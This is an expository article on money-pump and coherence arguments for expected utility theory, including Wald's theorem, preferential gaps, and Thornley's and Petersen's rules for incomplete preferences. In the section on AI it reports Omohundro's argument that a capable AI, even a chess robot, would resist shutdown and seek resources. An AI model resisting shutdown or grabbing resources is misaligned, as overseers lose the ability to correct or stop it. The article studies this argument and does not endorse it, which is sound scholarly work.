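The pattern continues for ever. Bet 1 also loses 1 if tails never comes, which has probability zero. Each bet is favourable. The first has an expected value of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, the second has 9 × 1/4 − 4 × 1/2 = 0.25, and the expected values of all the bets add up to 2. But an agent that takes every bet loses exactly 1 whatever happens, because the gain in each column is one less than the loss below it. An agent that took only the first hundred bets would still have a tiny chance of an enormous win, which would keep its total expectation positive. With infinitely many bets that chance disappears, and the step in the converse theorem that adds up expected values is no longer valid.

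These bets require a utility function with no upper limit, since the stakes roughly double each time. With such a function, even two trades can leave someone worse off. In another of the puzzles, Bill Gates owns a lottery ticket A whose expected value is infinite. For one cent he can exchange it for a ticket B, which has a 3/7 chance of being worth twice as much as A and a 4/7 chance of being worth half as much. (If A is worth only $1, B is worth $2 for certain.) The exchange looks favourable whatever A is worth, so he accepts. The officials then offer him, for another cent, a ticket related to B exactly as B is to A. He accepts again and gets back ticket A, having lost two cents.

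Putting an upper bound on utility would block both schemes. Arntzenius and colleagues would rather not require one, because some apparently coherent preferences can only be represented by an unbounded utility function. For example, someone might prefer even a tiny chance of a longer life to a guaranteed dollar, however tiny the chance, as long as the extra life is long enough.

A bound on utility would not help in their case of Satan's apple. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing within an hour. She may keep any finite number, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. Whatever she does with the other pieces, taking any one piece gives her more apple and doesn't affect whether the total is finite. If she is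 certain that her present choice won't influence her later ones, she takes every piece and God expels her, although she could have done better by refusing them all.

Arntzenius and colleagues maintain that Eve is perfectly rational and suffers only because she cannot bind herself to a plan. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues against excusing a decision rule on these grounds. Whether or not Eve is to blame, she maximises expected utility at every step and ends up with an outcome she likes less than one she could have had. The protection against sure loss therefore does not extend to endless sequences of choices.

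## Whether avoiding sure loss requires a utility function

Under the assumptions of the last section, an agent that maximises expected utility is safe from sure loss in any finite series of bets or trades. Several writers on AI have relied on the converse, that only such an agent is safe. If they are right, we can predict something about how a very capable AI system will choose before anyone builds one, since it presumably won't throw away things it values.

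The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, argued that self-improvement makes AI systems converge on an architecture from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. He reasoned that irrational choices waste a system's resources, so a system that can rewrite itself will remove whatever causes them. Omohundro (2008) concluded that even a chess-playing robot, if designed carelessly, would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument further in 2015 and 2019. In his view, many different theorems support expected utility, and no rival theory has comparable support.

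Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides the argument into three premises:

- Exploitability: for each of the four axioms, someone could offer an agent that violates it a series of trades ending in a guaranteed loss.
- Avoidance: AI systems at least roughly as capable as humans will not be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that these systems behave as if they maximise expected utility helps us predict what they will do.

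The exploitability and avoidance premises together imply that such systems satisfy the four axioms. By the representation theorem, the systems then behave as if they maximise expected utility. The third premise, informativeness, makes this conclusion useful. Bales thinks all three premises are false or unsupported as they stand, though he tries to defend a weaker version of each.

### Twenty dollars a trade

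The case for exploitability is strongest for cyclic preferences. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins with an academic in 1955 who holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000 because it pays much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges her $20 for each swap.

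| Trade | Contract she then holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant professor, $6,000 | $20 |
| 2 | Associate professor, $5,500 | $40 |
| 3 | Full professor, $5,000 | $60 |

She has her original contract back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again.

She falls for this because she treats each trade as if it were the last. Suppose the dean has to announce in advance that he will make only these three offers, each only if she accepts the one before. She can now use backward induction, working out her last choice first and then reasoning back to the present. She would accept the third trade, since she prefers the full professorship at a total cost of $60 to the associate one at $40. Accepting the second trade would therefore leave her a full professor who has paid $60, while refusing it would leave her an assistant professor who has paid $20. She prefers the assistant professorship,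 so she would refuse. The first trade therefore just gets her the assistant professorship for $20, and she accepts it. She prefers this contract to the one she started with, so the dean hasn't inflicted a sure loss.

### A pump that works on an agent with foresight

Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2000 that the dean can still take her money if he is persistent. Suppose he makes exactly three offers and repeats any offer she refuses. For simplicity, suppose also that only the swap from associate to full professor costs money, and that it costs $20. She will accept whatever he offers last. If she accepts the first offer, she will also accept the second, because accepting it leads to the full professorship for $20 and refusing it leads to the associate one. If she refuses the first offer, she will end up as an associate professor, by the same reasoning. She would rather pay $20 and be a full professor,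 so she accepts all three offers and pays $20 for the contract she already had.

This money pump depends on the agent predicting what she would do after refusing the first offer. By her own reasoning, that refusal would be irrational, and someone who had just acted irrationally might well doubt that she would choose sensibly from then on. Without that confidence, she can't make the prediction her calculation needs.

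*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids the problem by putting the request for money first. In the academic's case, accepting any offer ends her dealings with the dean.

```
She holds the full professorship
 |
 |-- offer 1: pay $20 to keep it ------> full professor, $20 poorer
 |
 '-- refuse
       |
       |-- offer 2: swap for nothing --> associate professor
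       |
       '-- refuse
             |
             |-- offer 3: swap --------> assistant professor
             |
             '-- refuse ---------------> full professor
```

At offer 3 she would become an assistant professor. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant positions, and she would take the associate one. So at offer 1 she chooses between paying $20 to remain a full professor and becoming an associate professor. She pays the $20, although she could have kept the same contract for free by refusing three times.

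The argument no longer depends on how she would behave after a mistake. Suppose refusing offer 1 were rational. She would then reach offer 2 still confident in her own rationality. Refusing again could not be rational, because she would expect to become an assistant professor and she prefers the associate post on offer. So she would take the associate post. But then refusing offer 1 would have got her something worse than the full professorship at $20, so refusing it could not have been rational.

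The loss can also be large. Suppose a difference of one cent never reverses any of her three preferences, however much she has already agreed to pay. The dean can then extend the sequence and open with a demand for just over $1,000,000. She accepts this first demand, although he needs to have about a hundred million further offers in reserve.

She could still avoid the loss by deciding at the outset to refuse every offer and sticking to that decision, which a later section examines. She could also treat "full professor, having paid $20 for what was free" as a different outcome from "full professor, $20 poorer" and dislike the first more. Gustafsson replies that we should distinguish two outcomes only if it can be rational to care about the difference, since otherwise no sequence of choices would ever be irrational. Even if philosophers should describe outcomes this way, a particular AI system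 might still care about the difference.

### From cycles to the four axioms

The money pump rules out cycles of strict preference, but the axioms require much more. Suppose someone can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in his coffee, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. He cares only about taste, so he is indifferent between one and two and between two and three. His preferences violate transitivity but contain no cycle of strict preference, so the dean's offers would not force him to pay.

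Gustafsson fixes this by attaching small costs to the options. If any cost, however small, breaks an indifference, he can turn these preferences into a strict cycle and use the same pump. But an agent with a preferential gap between two options may still have no preference between them when one gets slightly worse, so this argument works only for agents without such gaps. The other arguments in the book depend on one another in similar ways.

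| Condition | Gustafsson's argument for it | Other axioms it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| No cycles of strict preference | Money pump | None |
| Completeness | Money pump, with extra assumptions about how to choose across a gap | None |
| Transitivity | Money pump | Completeness |
| Independence, as strong as the theorem needs | Money pump | Completeness, transitivity |
| Continuity | An argument that stops short of a sure loss | All the others |

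A money-pump argument also supports a weaker form of independence without assuming any other axiom. The rest of the case depends on completeness, the subject of the next section.

### A penny to remove any risk

Someone violates continuity if he prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. Suppose he would also rather have two bars and lose a penny than have one bar. He prefers one bar to any gamble between two bars and death, so if he holds a ticket that gives him two bars with probability 0.999999 and otherwise kills him, he will pay a penny to exchange it for two bars with certainty. He would pay the same penny even if the risk of death were much smaller.

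This isn't a sure loss, because he might have died if he had kept his penny, though it may be odd for the price to stay fixed while the risk shrinks towards zero. Gustafsson calls the argument almost a money pump. It needs the further principle that a rational agent will not pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in the odds, and he grants that this may be less plausible than the principle against paying for what one could have kept for free.

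Bales sees no reason to expect AI systems to obey the further principle. A system built to prevent suffering might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so accept a fixed loss to avoid any chance of it. This wouldn't make the system easy to exploit, because if a swindler promised it an infinite benefit for £100, it would have to consider whether he was lying and whether some other use of the £100 offered a better chance of the same benefit.

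An agent can violate continuity and still provably avoid sure loss. Suppose it scores each outcome with two numbers. The first is 1 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't, and the second measures sweets and money. It compares lotteries by the expected value of the first number and uses the second only to break ties. These preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence, but no single utility function fits them. They are a simple case of the multidimensional utilities that Hausner studied. Expected scores still add up across the branches of a finite decision tree, so this agent keeps to its best plan for the same reason that a maximiser does, provided it conditionalises. Its best plan cannot leave it worse off in every case than some alternative would.

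Strictly speaking, avoiding sure loss does not require a utility function, but the exception is narrow. For any finite list of lotteries, a utility function that gives survival a large enough weight produces the agent's ranking, so an observer who saw finitely many choices could not distinguish the agent from one that maximizes that function.

### The theorems people cite

Writers on AI safety often say that "coherence theorems" establish the link between exploitability and expected utility. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the results they cite under this name and found no theorem showing that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless some utility function fits its preferences. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

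| Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function fits them. |
| Savage | Preferences that satisfy a different set of axioms fit some utility function together with some probabilities. |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Another representation theorem of the same kind. |
| Dutch book theorems | An agent risks a sure loss if its credences violate the probability axioms or it plans not to conditionalise. |
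| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain conditions have the structure of probabilities. |
| Wald's complete class theorem | Given complete and transitive preferences, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities. |

The three representation theorems concern preferences but not losses. The Dutch book theorems concern losses, but they constrain only credences. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) bounds the share of wealth that an incoherent predictor can lose for certain, but its result constrains the predictor's valuations of contracts, not its preferences. Cox's theorem involves neither preferences nor losses.

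Thornley also found gaps in Omohundro's 2007 derivation, which was meant to reach expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities alone. It leaves out completeness and continuity, and it treats a lack of cycles as if it were transitivity.

It is easy to mistake the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for a proof that every decision process other than expected utility maximisation is exploitable. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro, makes this mistake, although it also objects that the theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI system will be driven to become rational. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents the theorem as the classical "coherence theorem" in discussing why we should expect agents to maximise utility, but it makes clear that the conclusion depends on the four axioms.

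### Wald's theorem and the dispute over it

The complete class theorem, due to the statistician Abraham Wald, comes closest to what Thornley was looking for. Suppose a street vendor must choose her stock before she knows whether it will rain. The numbers are her utilities.

| Stock | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 8 | 2 |
| Ice cream | 0 | 10 |
| Sandwiches | 3 | 5 |

Neither umbrellas nor ice cream beats sandwiches in both kinds of weather. But if she tosses a fair coin to choose between the two, she averages 4 in the rain and 6 in the dry, which is better than sandwiches either way, so sandwiches are dominated. They are also never the best choice by expected utility, because umbrellas beat them if the probability of rain is above 0.375 and ice cream beats them if it is below 0.625.

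Suppose a better supplier raises the payoff from sandwiches to 6 in the rain and 7 in the dry. A mixture would match the 6 only if she chose umbrellas at least 75% of the time, and would match the 7 only if she chose them at most 37.5% of the time. No mixture does both, so sandwiches are undominated. They also now maximise expected utility for any probability of rain between 1/3 and 5/7.

Wald's theorem shows that the two properties always go together when there are finitely many states and options. If we plot each option as a point, with its score in the rain on one axis and its score in dry weather on the other, the options and their mixtures fill a triangle. An undominated choice lies on the upper right edge, where we can draw a straight line that touches the triangle without cutting through it. The slope of this line gives the relative weights of rain and dry weather, and these weights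 are the probabilities. The same argument covers a vendor who hears a forecast before choosing, since each policy for responding to forecasts has an average score in each kind of weather.

Yudkowsky replied to Thornley that this is a coherence theorem once we add the missing assumptions, and that money pumps can supply them. An agent with cyclic preferences will pay a penny for each swap and end up with what it started with. An agent with a preferential gap between two options doesn't object to swapping either for the other, so an exploiter can use the gap to complete a cycle.

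Thornley answered that the theorem presupposes complete and transitive preferences, and that these pumps don't establish either property. The first pump rules out only cycles. An agent can escape the second pump by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down, a rule tested in the next section. If the vendor's preferences are incomplete, she can't fill every cell of her table with a single number, so the proof can't start because it has no points to plot and no line to give the probabilities.

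The table shows that, even for a vendor without gaps, the theorem derives only her probabilities and takes her utilities as given. Treating the coin toss as worth 4 in the rain, halfway between 8 and 0, also assumes that she already maximises expected utility when she knows the odds.

Yudkowsky objected that a rock isn't dominated either, since it has no preferences, and asked for an example of a powerful agent that is neither dominated nor a maximiser of expected utility. Thornley pointed out that a rock does fit a utility function, one that is indifferent between all outcomes. His own example was an agent, as powerful as one likes, with a gap in its preferences between two options that persists when one of them gets slightly worse. The agent that puts survival before sweets would also meet Yudkowsky's request, but it behaves so much like a maximiser that Yudkowsky could reasonably dismiss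 it. An agent whose gaps greatly affect its behaviour would answer his challenge best.

The two are closer on what to expect in practice. Thornley accepts that someone who builds the most powerful agent they can, without understanding precisely how it works, may well end up with something close to an expected utility maximiser. But he disputes the claim that an agent deliberately built otherwise would probably become a maximiser because of money pumps.

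### Whether capable systems would avoid exploitation

Gustafsson's arguments are about rationality, and he holds that preferences are irrational if they would trap an agent in even one possible situation, however unlikely. This principle can't support a prediction about AI systems, because training and competition remove only weaknesses that do harm in practice. The case for Bales's second premise is that people will work hard to make AI systems competent, the market will favour the most competent ones, and AI systems will help improve their successors. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, all three pressures should reduce exploitability.

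Bales agrees that they would reduce it, but doubts they would eliminate it. Company boards operate under strong competitive pressure, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director's preferences can be transitive, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Successive governments in a democracy can produce a similar cycle. These institutions survive, so the weakness must do little harm or come with compensating benefits. He also notes evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, perhaps because richer preferences are harder to keep consistent. He calls these considerations "handwavey", and they are only suggestive. A board can adopt rules against reopening a vote, for instance, and it rarely faces an opponent who can make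 it a long series of offers.

Bales's argument about costs and benefits is stronger. A weakness does no harm if nobody exploits it, and to exploit it an adversary has to know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have something to trade. If the preferences concern a rare mineral, for example, the adversary needs access to that mineral. Satisfying the axioms also gives little protection against a determined adversary, who can still lie, make threats or rely on better information. But Bales acknowledges that circumstances can produce a damaging series of choices without any adversary, and that an adversary with an AI system's source code might find weaknesses that would be hard to find in a human.

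Immunity to sure loss also has drawbacks. Effort spent on making preferences consistent could go into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets better. Exact maximisation is computationally intractable for an agent that represents the world in fine detail, although approximations may be feasible. And an AI system with cyclic preferences may not want a successor without them. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and could train a successor that prefers A to C. The successor would pay to get A instead of C, which the original system would see as paying to make things worse. This counts against Omohundro's version of the argument, in which a system removes its own irrationality because doing so serves its goals.

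Bales concludes that these pressures will push AI systems towards behaving like agents that can't be exploited, especially in situations that they meet often and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. A system might therefore look like a maximiser in nearly all its dealings with people and still have preference cycles that no human could find or exploit. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is only to predict behaviour.

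### How much the prediction would tell us

Even a system that satisfied all four axioms might be hard to predict because, as Shah showed, any behaviour fits some utility function over histories. In Bales's example, an agent pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple. It may value a different item most at each trade.

To make a prediction, we have to limit which utility functions and probabilities the system might have. Bales suggests two sources for these limits. We could study systems trained with current methods and assume that later ones will resemble them, or we could argue that successful agents tend to have simple goals. A function that gives one point for every chess game won, no matter when or where, would be simple but alarming, since an agent could always use more resources to win more games. But both approaches require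 knowledge of what future AI systems would be like, and the original argument was attractive because it required almost none.

The first premise needs the same limits. The agent with the fruit has suffered a sure loss only if having an apple at the end is the same outcome to it as having one at the start, which depends on what the agent cares about. Until we know what it cares about, we can't tell whether it has been exploited, let alone whether it will learn to avoid exploitation.

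Knowing what a system cares about may be more useful than the theorem. Bales raises this possibility and asks whether it would be enough to know what goals AI systems have and that they pursue them fairly competently. He would still keep expected utility theory as one model among several, alongside game theory and less formal accounts of goal-directed behaviour.

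## Choosing without ranking every pair of options

The money pumps for transitivity and for full independence assume that the agent has no preferential gaps. If an agent with gaps can avoid sure loss, the pump for completeness fails and the others don't apply either. Much of the case for a utility function therefore depends on how such an agent chooses when it can't rank its options.

### Telling a gap from indifference

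Suppose a woman can have either a watch worth $10,000 or her family's long-lost photo album, and she has no preference between them. To find out whether she is indifferent, we can apply the small-improvement test by improving one option slightly and asking again. Any improvement, however small, turns indifference into a preference. If she were indifferent between the watch and $10,000 in cash, for example, an extra dollar on either side would make her prefer that side. But adding $1,000 to the watch may still leave her with no preference between it and the album. She would then have a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that persists through some improvements.

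One way to model the gap, which Elliott Thornley has used, is to suppose that she has no exact exchange rate between money and sentiment. The watch scores 10 for money and 0 for sentiment, the album scores 0 and 10, and each $1,000 adds one point for money. The weight on sentiment can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and the two weights sum to 1. She prefers one option to another only if it scores higher at every weight in that range. Scores change linearly with the weight, so we need to compare the options only at 0.4 and 0.6.

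| Option | Score if sentiment weighs 0.4 | Score if sentiment weighs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Watch and $1,000 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Watch | 6 | 4 |
| Watch less $1,000 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Album | 4 | 6 |

She prefers the three watch options in the order listed and has a gap between each of them and the album. But if we added more than $5,000 to the watch, she would prefer it to the album at every weight.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, the AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell give the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of the other two. As with any preferential gap, no utility function fits these preferences, because anchovy would need the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom, whose utilities must differ.

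The small-improvement test can wrongly suggest that someone's preferences are incomplete. A man who can't taste one extra lump of sugar is indifferent between a cup with one lump and a cup with two. He prefers a cup with three lumps to the cup with one, but he is also indifferent between three lumps and two. He responds as someone with incomplete preferences would, although his preferences are complete but not transitive. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives the exact rationality conditions under which tests of this kind reveal incompleteness.

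### The pump for completeness

In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for preferential gaps. In the woman's case, a dealer offers her the album for her watch, then offers to return the watch if she gives back the album and pays $1,000.

```
She holds the watch
 |
 |-- keep it -----------------------> watch
 |
 '-- swap it for the album
       |
       |-- keep the album ----------> album
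       |
       '-- swap back for a fee -----> watch less $1,000
```

She has no preference between the watch and the album, so she may accept the first offer. She has no preference between the album and the watch less $1,000, so she may accept the second. If she accepts both, she has paid $1,000 for the watch she started with, even though she knew in advance what the dealer would offer.

This pump is non-forcing, because the woman's preferences permit both trades but require neither. She could refuse either trade without acting against any preference, and one refusal would save her the money. The academic with cyclic preferences, by contrast, had to pay the dean or act against a preference.

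In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson gets a forcing version by adding a principle of precaution. Roughly, an agent should avoid reaching a choice that could leave it worse off and couldn't leave it better off. In this tree, the principle would stop the woman from taking the album, since she could then make the bad swap. But she makes that later choice herself and can keep the album. Precaution makes sense for an agent that chooses at random whenever it has no preference and ignores what it did before, but an agent that can rely on its own later choices doesn't need it.

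### Remembering the options one turned down

Thornley proposes a rule that blocks the pump. An agent that has turned down an option will not later choose anything it strictly disprefers to that option. Once the woman has given up the watch for the album, she can't accept the watch less $1,000.

Thornley proves that a rule like this never makes the agent act against its own preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and it can use backward induction to predict its later choices.

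Suppose the agent can take X now or move on to a choice between Y and Z. If it uses backward induction, it will move on only if at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X. After it moves on, the rule could conflict with a preference only if it forbade one option, say Y, for being worse than X, while the agent strictly preferred Y to Z. By transitivity, Z would then also be worse than X, so the agent would have taken X at the start. The same reasoning extends to trees with more outcomes.

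The rule is a form of resolute choice, but it doesn't require acting against a strict preference. The woman's resolution only decides between options that she can't rank. By contrast, if the academic resolves to refuse all the dean's offers, she will at some point have to turn down a contract that she strictly prefers to the one she has.

Wentworth had earlier proposed a different approach, which treats an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee of subagents. Each subagent has its own utility function and can veto a trade that makes it worse off. The woman's committee would have one member that gives sentiment a weight of 0.4 and another that gives it 0.6. The member that cares more about money vetoes the swap of the watch for the album, which stops the dealer.

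But the committee can also miss a sure gain. Suppose the second offer would give the woman the watch and $1,000 in return for the album. The same member still vetoes the first swap, so she keeps the watch when she could have had the watch and the money. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that the subagents would do better by making a deal in advance, which in this case could be to accept both trades. More generally, they conclude that agents with gaps in their preferences tend to bind themselves in ways that fill those gaps, so an agent that avoids dominated strategies ends up maximising utility.

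Thornley replied that the committee loses out because it considers each trade in isolation. He extended his rule to whole sequences of trades and called this version the Caprice Rule. The agent rejects a sequence if another available sequence leads to a result that is at least as good on each of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. It may choose any of the remaining sequences. The woman would reject keeping the watch alone, because she could get the watch and $1,000. She could still choose either the album or the watch with $1,000, so she could avoid the loss without completing her preferences.

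### When equal options are not equally safe

Thornley's proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive. Sami Petersen's results instead assume a condition weaker than the full transitivity axiom. Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) illustrates this weaker condition with a teacher who knows her students' abilities only as ranges of marks.

| | Maths | English |
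|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

She treats two students as on a par in a subject if their ranges overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob, because Ann is clearly better at maths and not clearly worse at English. Bob and Carol are each clearly better at one subject, so she ranks them equal. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, so she doesn't rank them against each other. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol, but Bradley thinks she can reasonably decline.

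Her ranking does satisfy Suzumura consistency, which requires that if each option in a chain is at least as good as the next, the last is not strictly better than the first. The economist Kotaro Suzumura proved that preferences satisfy this condition if and only if someone could fill in their gaps to get a complete and transitive ranking. The teacher could do so by placing Ann above Carol. The man with the sugar fails the condition because he finds one lump at least as good as two and two at least as good as three, but strictly prefers three to one.

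Suppose the teacher must give one student a prize. The usual rule for incomplete preferences, maximality, removes every option that some other option strictly beats. It removes Bob and leaves Ann and Carol. Bradley finds this too permissive, since Carol is no better than Bob, whom the teacher has just ruled out. His alternative, strong maximality, works in rounds:

1. Remove every option that another option strictly beats.
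2. Remove every remaining option that is equal to one already removed.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing more goes.

Carol goes in the second round, and Ann wins the prize. If preferences are transitive, as the woman's are, strong maximality gives the same result as maximality.

Bradley proves that, with finitely many alternatives, strong maximality always leaves at least one option if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent. If the man with the sugar applied it to his three cups, he would rule out one lump because three is better, then two because he ranks it equal to one, then three because he ranks it equal to two, and no cup would be left. His preferences are complete, while the teacher would still have an option despite the gap in hers. This fits a suggestion by van Hees and colleagues that small-improvement cases threaten the possibility of rational choice only if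 the preferences behind them are complete.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Strong maximality alone doesn't protect the woman from the dealer. Once she holds the album, her remaining options are the album and the watch less $1,000. Neither beats the other, so both survive. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, adds a condition that uses the agent's earlier choices. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, a plan is acceptable at a given point if

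- it is strongly maximal among the plans available at that point, and
- no other such plan was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

At the start, strong maximality allowed the woman to plan for the watch or the album, but not for the watch less $1,000, because the watch was available. Once she holds the album, she can keep it or swap it for the watch less $1,000, and both plans meet the first condition. Of the two, only keeping the album was acceptable at the start, so the second condition rules out the swap. The second condition only narrows the choice among plans that meet the first, so it never requires her to choose something she disprefers.

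Petersen distinguishes two kinds of protection against money pumps. An agent is unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it. It is opportunistic if no non-forcing pump works on it either, so it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. He proves different results for different styles of choice, all for agents with Suzumura-consistent preferences.

| Style of choice | Chance events | Rule | What Petersen proves |
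|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | None | Strong maximality | Unexploitable |
| Naive | None | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Opportunistic |
| Naive | Probabilities that don't depend on later plans | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Acceptable plans stay acceptable, and unacceptable ones stay unacceptable |
| Sophisticated | None | Strong maximality | Not always opportunistic |
| Sophisticated | None | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Opportunistic |
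| Sophisticated | Any, including probabilities that depend on later plans | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Acceptable plans stay acceptable, and unacceptable ones stay unacceptable |

A forcing pump can't exploit an agent whose preferences are Suzumura consistent, even if the agent is myopic. Such a pump has to lead the agent round a cycle of weak preferences that includes at least one strict preference, and Suzumura consistency rules out these cycles. But this result would still hold if the woman lost her $1,000, because nothing forced her to make the trades.

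The negative result for sophisticated agents concerns ties. Backward induction requires the agent to predict its later choice, but it can't make a single prediction if two options tie. Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes solving the problem once for each way of breaking the tie and then comparing the solutions. This isn't enough with strong maximality. Suppose the teacher must first either give the prize to Ann or move on to a choice between Bob and Carol. If she assumes she would later choose Bob, she picks Ann now. If she assumes she would choose Carol, she can't rank Ann against Carol, so either is acceptable. Carol may therefore win, although strong maximality excludes her when the teacher considers all three students at once. Petersen attributes this to backward induction making only local comparisons. Dynamic Strong Maximality also takes account of which plans were acceptable earlier, and he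 proves that an agent using it always reaches an outcome that is strongly maximal in the whole tree.

The results with chance events also assume that the agent's preferences stay fixed and that it values a plan by averaging over what might happen. Petersen represents an agent with gaps by one probability function and a set of utility functions, and the agent prefers a plan only if every function in the set ranks it higher. The woman's range of weights is a simple example of such a set. (A later section discusses agents with several probability functions.) For naive agents, the results also assume that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. This assumption fails if a reliable predictor fills a transparent box according to what she expects the agent to do after seeing its contents. The guarantee for sophisticated agents that follow Dynamic Strong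 Maximality holds even in that case.

Resolute agents get the same protection almost by definition, because they choose an acceptable plan at the start and carry it out, so Petersen gives no separate proof for them.

### Boxes with unknown contents

When outcomes depend on chance, an agent with gaps in its ranking needs preferences over gambles as well as outcomes, and philosophers disagree about what those preferences should be. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two closed boxes contains the woman's watch and which contains the album. Someone then adds $1,000 to the left box.

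| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Watch and $1,000 | Album and $1,000 |
| Right box | Album | Watch |

However the coin lands, she has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. But each box gives her an even chance of the watch or the album, and only the left one includes $1,000. Philosophers call this opaque sweetening, because the money is added to one of the items and she can't see which.

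Francis and Gustafsson's *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* discusses two principles that conflict over which box she may take. Stochastic Dominance requires her to prefer one gamble to another if it gives her the same chances of outcomes she prefers, so she must take the left box. Statewise Maximality permits her not to prefer one gamble to another if the second is guaranteed not to give her a worse outcome than the first. The right box never gives her anything worse than the left one would have, so she may take it.

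The argument for allowing her to choose the right box is that she would have no preference if she knew how the coin had landed, so she needn't have one now. Francis and Gustafsson call this the Argument from Full Information. They reject it, along with an argument from the primacy of final outcomes, and side with Stochastic Dominance.

There is also a conflict with transitivity, a connection that the philosopher Ryan Doody examined in 2019. It appears when we add a third box that contains the watch if the coin lands heads and the album if it lands tails. The left box is better than the third by $1,000 in either case. The third box gives the same chances of the same items as the right box, so it seems reasonable to be indifferent between them. By transitivity, the left box must then be better than the right box. Anyone who allows her to take the right box has to reject one of these steps.

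Petersen's assumptions about chance events already imply a preference for the left box. Its expected scores are 5.6 and 5.4 at the two ends of the woman's range of weights, while the right box scores 5 at both. If she defends taking the right box, his theorems with chance events don't describe her preferences. His guarantees for trees without chance events still apply to her, because they don't depend on how she compares gambles.

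### Offers that may never come

Another objection is that real agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. Suppose the woman can swap the watch for the album, after which there is a 50% chance that a dealer will offer her the watch and $1,000 for the album. If she swaps, she will have either the album, which she doesn't consider worse than the watch, or the watch and $1,000, which is better. It can seem that she ought to swap, and that an agent facing many such possibilities ought to complete its preferences in advance.

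Thornley replies that she should compare the options as gambles. If she swaps and accepts any later offer, she has an even chance of the album or the watch and $1,000, with expected scores of 5.3 and 5.2 at the two ends of her range. Keeping the watch scores 6 and 4. She has no preference between the two plans, so by her own standards keeping the watch isn't dominated.

The objection relies on the principle that she must prefer a gamble that may turn out better and can't turn out worse, where a gap counts as "not worse". This principle would give her cyclic preferences in an example with four options that depend on a coin toss.

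| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Album | Album | Album |
| First gamble | Album less $1,000 | Watch and $1,000 |
| Watch | Watch | Watch |
| Second gamble | Watch less $1,000 | Album and $1,000 |

Under the principle, she must prefer each option to the one below it, because it is better by $1,000 on one side of the coin and there is a gap on the other. She must also prefer the second gamble to the album for the same reason, so her preferences form a cycle. This would make her vulnerable to a forcing money pump, even though the principle is meant to protect her from dominated strategies.

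The agent's guarantee holds even when offers are uncertain, provided the agent has a model of which offers are likely and compares plans as gambles. Neither this agent nor a utility maximiser is guaranteed to be content with its choice in hindsight. If its model is wrong, either may miss trades it would have liked.

Uncertain offers can still rule out some combinations of choices. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two dealers the woman meets. If the coin lands heads, she will have the watch and can swap it for the album. If it lands tails, she will have the album and can swap it for the watch and $1,000.

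| Plan | Heads | Tails | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never swap | Watch | Album | 5 | 5 |
| Always swap | Album | Watch and $1,000 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Swap only on heads | Album | Album | 4 | 6 |
| Swap only on tails | Watch | Watch and $1,000 | 6.3 | 4.2 |

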